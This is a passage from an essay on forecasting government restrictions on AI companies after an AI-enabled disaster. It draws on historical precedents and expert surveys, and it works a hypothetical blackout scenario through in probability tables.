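The Option Space offers its conditions as a rough guide to what might matter, not as a predictive model. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, met them unusually well. Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain chemicals might destroy ozone, and industry held off regulation for about ten years. When researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations programme had already prepared a framework for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987.

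These conditions are too strict to use for forecasting national restrictions. The FDA stopped Penn's trials without an international body or any harm outside the United States, and Europe froze GM approvals without evidence that GM crops had hurt anyone. A disaster in one country could therefore bring a strong national response and no treaty.

### What existing forecasts cover

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the most useful forecasts. Its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35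 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that if the event happened at all, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 15 per cent chance of a major AI disaster in the next few years (a quarter of 62 per cent).

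The median expert also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Major disasters could account for only about 15 of those 50 percentage points, even if every one led to a restriction. The comparison is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, but it implies that most experts expect governments to restrict an AI release without a major disaster. The forecasters who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and to the EU's new powers over AI developers.

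The experts had given only a 25 per cent chance of a restriction by 2028, but one may have occurred within weeks of the survey. The June export order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, though it did not count because the public already had access to the models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). That counts only if pressure without a formal order is a restriction.

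The institute did not ask what governments would do after a disaster, but its forecasters disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity partly because some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. The size of the panel varies between surveys. One in 2025 had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the panel's report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

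A much smaller exercise addressed the question more directly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions about AI. One was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Seven superforecasters put the chance of both at 6 per cent on average.

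This figure is the chance that the deaths and a poor response both happen, so it does not give the chance of a poor response once the deaths have happened. Nor does it imply that the response would probably be good. A forecaster who put the chance of the deaths at 7 per cent would be predicting that governments would almost certainly respond badly to them. One who put it at 30 per cent would be predicting only a one in five chance of a bad response.

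In the same exercise, five experts thought human extinction would be about twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. One reader asked why such an event would not instead lead governments to make AI safer. A researcher replying for the Forecasting Research Institute warned against reading much into answers from so few people. In a separate study, experts who were worried about AI said warning shots involving many deaths or heavy damage would make them less worried, mainly because they expected society to respond.

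That study had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debate it for eight weeks in 2023. One of their main disagreements was how well society would respond to dangerous AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had grown after the release of GPT-4. So some experts already account for a government response in their risk estimates, but nobody has surveyed a large group about that response directly.

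### How AI companies plan for the day after

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms are privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and don't treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

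The planners assume that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress a few weeks after the article appeared, would move fast to shut AI down but would face three obstacles. Many members of Congress know little about AI. The economy now depends heavily on spending on AI infrastructure. People can already download many open-weight models, and most cybersecurity specialists think the only defence against harmful uses of these models is more AI.

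The insiders' timetable is far more alarming than the panel's estimate of a 15 per cent chance by 2031. The gap is partly due to different definitions, because a blackout could cause a political crisis without killing 50 people or costing $100 billion. People who talk to reporters about a coming disaster are also not a random sample of the industry.

According to the account, the executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster, so they are concentrating on educating its members. If a ready proposal matters as much as Kingdon thought, the companies' own proposals could have an advantage. In 1975 the recombinant DNA scientists similarly avoided legislation by writing most of the rules for their own research. Rules written by AI companies would probably let them resume work quickly after a disaster, and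 might be weaker than rules written by their critics.

### A procedure for making the forecast

"How would governments respond?" is too vague to have a probability. A forecaster can make it manageable in five steps:

1. **Describe the disaster and set a deadline.** "A four-day blackout, and the American response within a year" is something that people can later check.
2. **Split the response into separate questions.** Does any government act? Does it restrict one company, several or all of them? How fast does it act, how strictly, and for how long?
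3. **Choose a reference class**, meaning the set of past cases from which to take a starting probability. It should include accidents that led to nothing.
4. **Adjust the starting figure** for four things: whether people can tell who caused the harm, whether the company behaved badly, whether a bill is ready, and whether some official already has the power to act.
5. **Repeat the estimate for each plausible version of events**, then average the results according to how likely each version is.

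The choice of reference class matters most and can determine the forecast before any adjustment. A forecaster who starts from Europe's GM moratorium will expect years of restrictions, while one who starts from the StarLink corn case will expect almost none.

Ten past harmful events give a reasonable starting estimate of how likely a disaster is to bring restrictions on a whole industry or method: the elixir deaths of 1937, the radium tonic of the same era, thalidomide, Three Mile Island, Gelsinger's death, StarLink, the French leukaemias, the Cruise robotaxi accident, the chatbot suicides and the Hugging Face breach. Three of the ten, the elixir deaths, thalidomide and the leukaemias, led to a stop or a tougher approval rule that covered many products. The older cases are famous partly because laws followed, so 25 per cent within a year is a fairer starting estimate than 30 per cent.

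Restrictions on a single product are much more common. In five of these cases (the elixir, Gelsinger, StarLink, the leukaemias and Cruise), officials had identified a product or method and had some power over it, and they acted within months every time. No agency has such clear authority over AI models, so 80 per cent is a more cautious starting estimate than 100.

A forecast based on ordinary cyberattacks would give lower figures. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government issued new security rules for pipeline operators but none for the people who make software that hackers use. If officials saw an AI attack mainly as a security failure at a power company, they might do the same.

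### A worked example: four days without power

Suppose that in mid-2027 a cyberattack cuts off electricity to several million Americans for four days. About 40 people die, some of them at home on medical equipment. According to early reports, AI agents did most of the hacking. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The table covers American restrictions within a year. It assumes that the model ran on its developer's own servers and that the law is as it stood in December 2026, with a kill switch bill before Congress and an export power that the Commerce Department has used once.

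| What investigators report in the first month | Chance | Any binding restriction on an AI company or model | A stop or approval rule for several companies | A general halt to training the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's model did it, and the company had ignored warnings | 25% | 95% | 45% | 8% |
| One company's model did it, with no serious misconduct | 35% | 80% | 25% | 4% |
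| No agreement on which model did it | 40% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| **Weighted average** | | **64%** | **23%** | **4%** |

The row without misconduct uses the starting figures of 80 and 25 per cent. Misconduct raises both, because it suggests that the problem goes beyond one accident, as the FDA concluded at Penn. If nobody can agree on the culprit, the figures fall sharply. They don't fall to zero, because the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, when no disaster had happened. The figures for a general halt are low because none of the ten events led to one. China, investors and hundreds of millions of users would make an AI halt even harder.

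Each average is the sum of a column's entries, each multiplied by the chance of its row. For any binding restriction, the average is 25 per cent of 95, plus 35 per cent of 80, plus 40 per cent of 30, or about 64.

*Speed* depends on whether officials use an existing power or wait for a new law. If they use an existing power, the first order has perhaps a 70 per cent chance of coming within a month of investigators identifying the model, since California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. A new federal law would probably take a year or more, even with a bill ready. Congress took less than a year after the elixir deaths, but it had already debated the bill for years.

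*Strictness* should depend on who would lose something they could not easily replace. Most customers could switch to a rival's model, so a complete suspension of one model is quite likely. Officials would probably make exceptions for power companies and security firms that used the model to defend themselves. An order covering every developer would more likely stop new models than withdraw those already in use.

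An average *length*, such as "about a year", would be a poor forecast because the plausible outcomes are much shorter or much longer. An order against one company might end within two months, because the company can repair its safeguards and ask for release. The June 2026 controls lasted 18 days. Perhaps one such order in ten would become permanent because the company gave up, as Penn and General Motors did. A stop that stayed in place until Congress had created a regulator and the regulator had written its rules could easily last three years.

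### If the attackers used an open-weight model

The forecast changes a good deal if the attackers downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers. No developer would have records of what they did, so investigators would be less likely to agree on which model the attackers used. Suppose the chance of agreement falls from 60 to 35 per cent. Suppose also that if investigators agree, there is a 60 per cent chance of some restriction and a 30 per cent chance of one that covers several companies, and that if they don't agree, those chances are 25 and 8 per cent.

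| Within a year | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding restriction on an AI company or model | 64% | 37% |
| A stop or approval rule for several companies | 23% | 16% |
| A general halt to training the most advanced models | 4% | 2% |

A restriction of any kind is much less likely if the model is open-weight than if it is hosted, because officials have no single company to order to switch it off. When they do impose restrictions, about 42 per cent cover several companies, compared with 36 per cent in the hosted case. Open-weight restrictions are slightly broader because officials can stop the next such model only before its developer publishes it, and a rule about publishing would apply to everyone.

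An attacker may use both Chinese and American models. In a recent theft from South Korean financial firms, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to Curi, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell the data. Politicians could blame a Chinese developer, an American one, the banks or only the thief, and each choice would lead to a different policy.

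In 2022, one commenter on lc's post thought controls on AI would fail if anyone could build a dangerous AI on an old laptop, but could be surprisingly effective if building one took specialised hardware that only large companies could afford. Both conditions are now partly true. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which governments can find and control. Running a published model can take far less computing power, so controls on training come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

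### Why multiplying the factors gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the factors' separate probabilities can give the wrong forecast, because one factor may depend on another. In the hosted example, investigators agree on a model 60 per cent of the time and find that the company ignored warnings 25 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 15 per cent chance of both, but the chance in the table is 25 per cent, because investigators can only discover that a company ignored warnings once they know which company to investigate. At Penn, too, inspectors found the broken rules because Gelsinger's death had prompted them to look.

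The other factors are also connected. Proof of misconduct makes it easier to pass a waiting bill, and public anger makes officials more willing to use powers they already have. If a forecaster gave the bill and the officials' willingness a 50 per cent chance each and multiplied all four probabilities, the result would be under 4 per cent, far below the table's 23 per cent for restrictions on several companies.

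Multiplying the factors also rules out any restriction when one factor is missing. Yet the FDA stopped 27 gene therapy trials in 2003 without finding any misconduct, and five European governments blocked GM crops without a culprit.

Forecasters can multiply probabilities only when each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. The calculation from the 2026 survey works because the forecasters estimated the chance of a disaster by 2031 on the assumption that one would happen by 2050. McCaslin and colleagues handled four connected events by listing all 16 possible combinations and making sure that each superforecaster's probabilities for them added up to 100 per cent. This takes longer, but it forces people to notice that bad events tend to happen together. A forecaster working alone can get most of the benefit from three or four well-chosen scenarios.

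### Signs that should change the estimate

Some developments would justify changing these figures before any disaster happens.

| Sign | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Congress lets an agency inspect AI companies or shut down a model | Restrictions become more likely and much faster |
| Courts decide that using a model over the internet does not count as an export | The Commerce Department loses its quickest power |
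| Law requires developers to keep records and report incidents | Investigators can name a culprit more often |
| Many more voters call AI their most important issue | Restrictions on several companies become more likely |
| The United States and China agree on limits | The argument that a pause would help China weakens |
| Hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on a few models | Officials allow more exceptions and avoid general stops |
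| Open-weight models match the best hosted ones | The lower open-weight figures apply to more disasters |
| Smaller attacks become routine without any response | People get used to them, so a large one causes less shock |

Advance public commitments would be another good sign. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree beforehand that, if a particular demonstration of AI's dangers succeeded, something would have to be done. A politician who has publicly promised this will find it harder to dismiss the event.

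A forecaster would learn more from the first two weeks after a disaster than from any of this. If the developer quickly shows that its own model was responsible, a restriction on that company becomes very likely. Evidence that the developer switched off its monitoring or hid earlier incidents should raise the chance of wider rules. If the president instead blames a foreign government or the power company, AI restrictions should become less likely, and new funding for AI-based defence becomes more likely.

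A second, similar disaster should change the forecast most, as the second French leukaemia case changed the FDA's response. If AI agents running on a different company's model caused another blackout a few months later, a forecaster could reasonably double the 23 per cent chance of restrictions on several companies.
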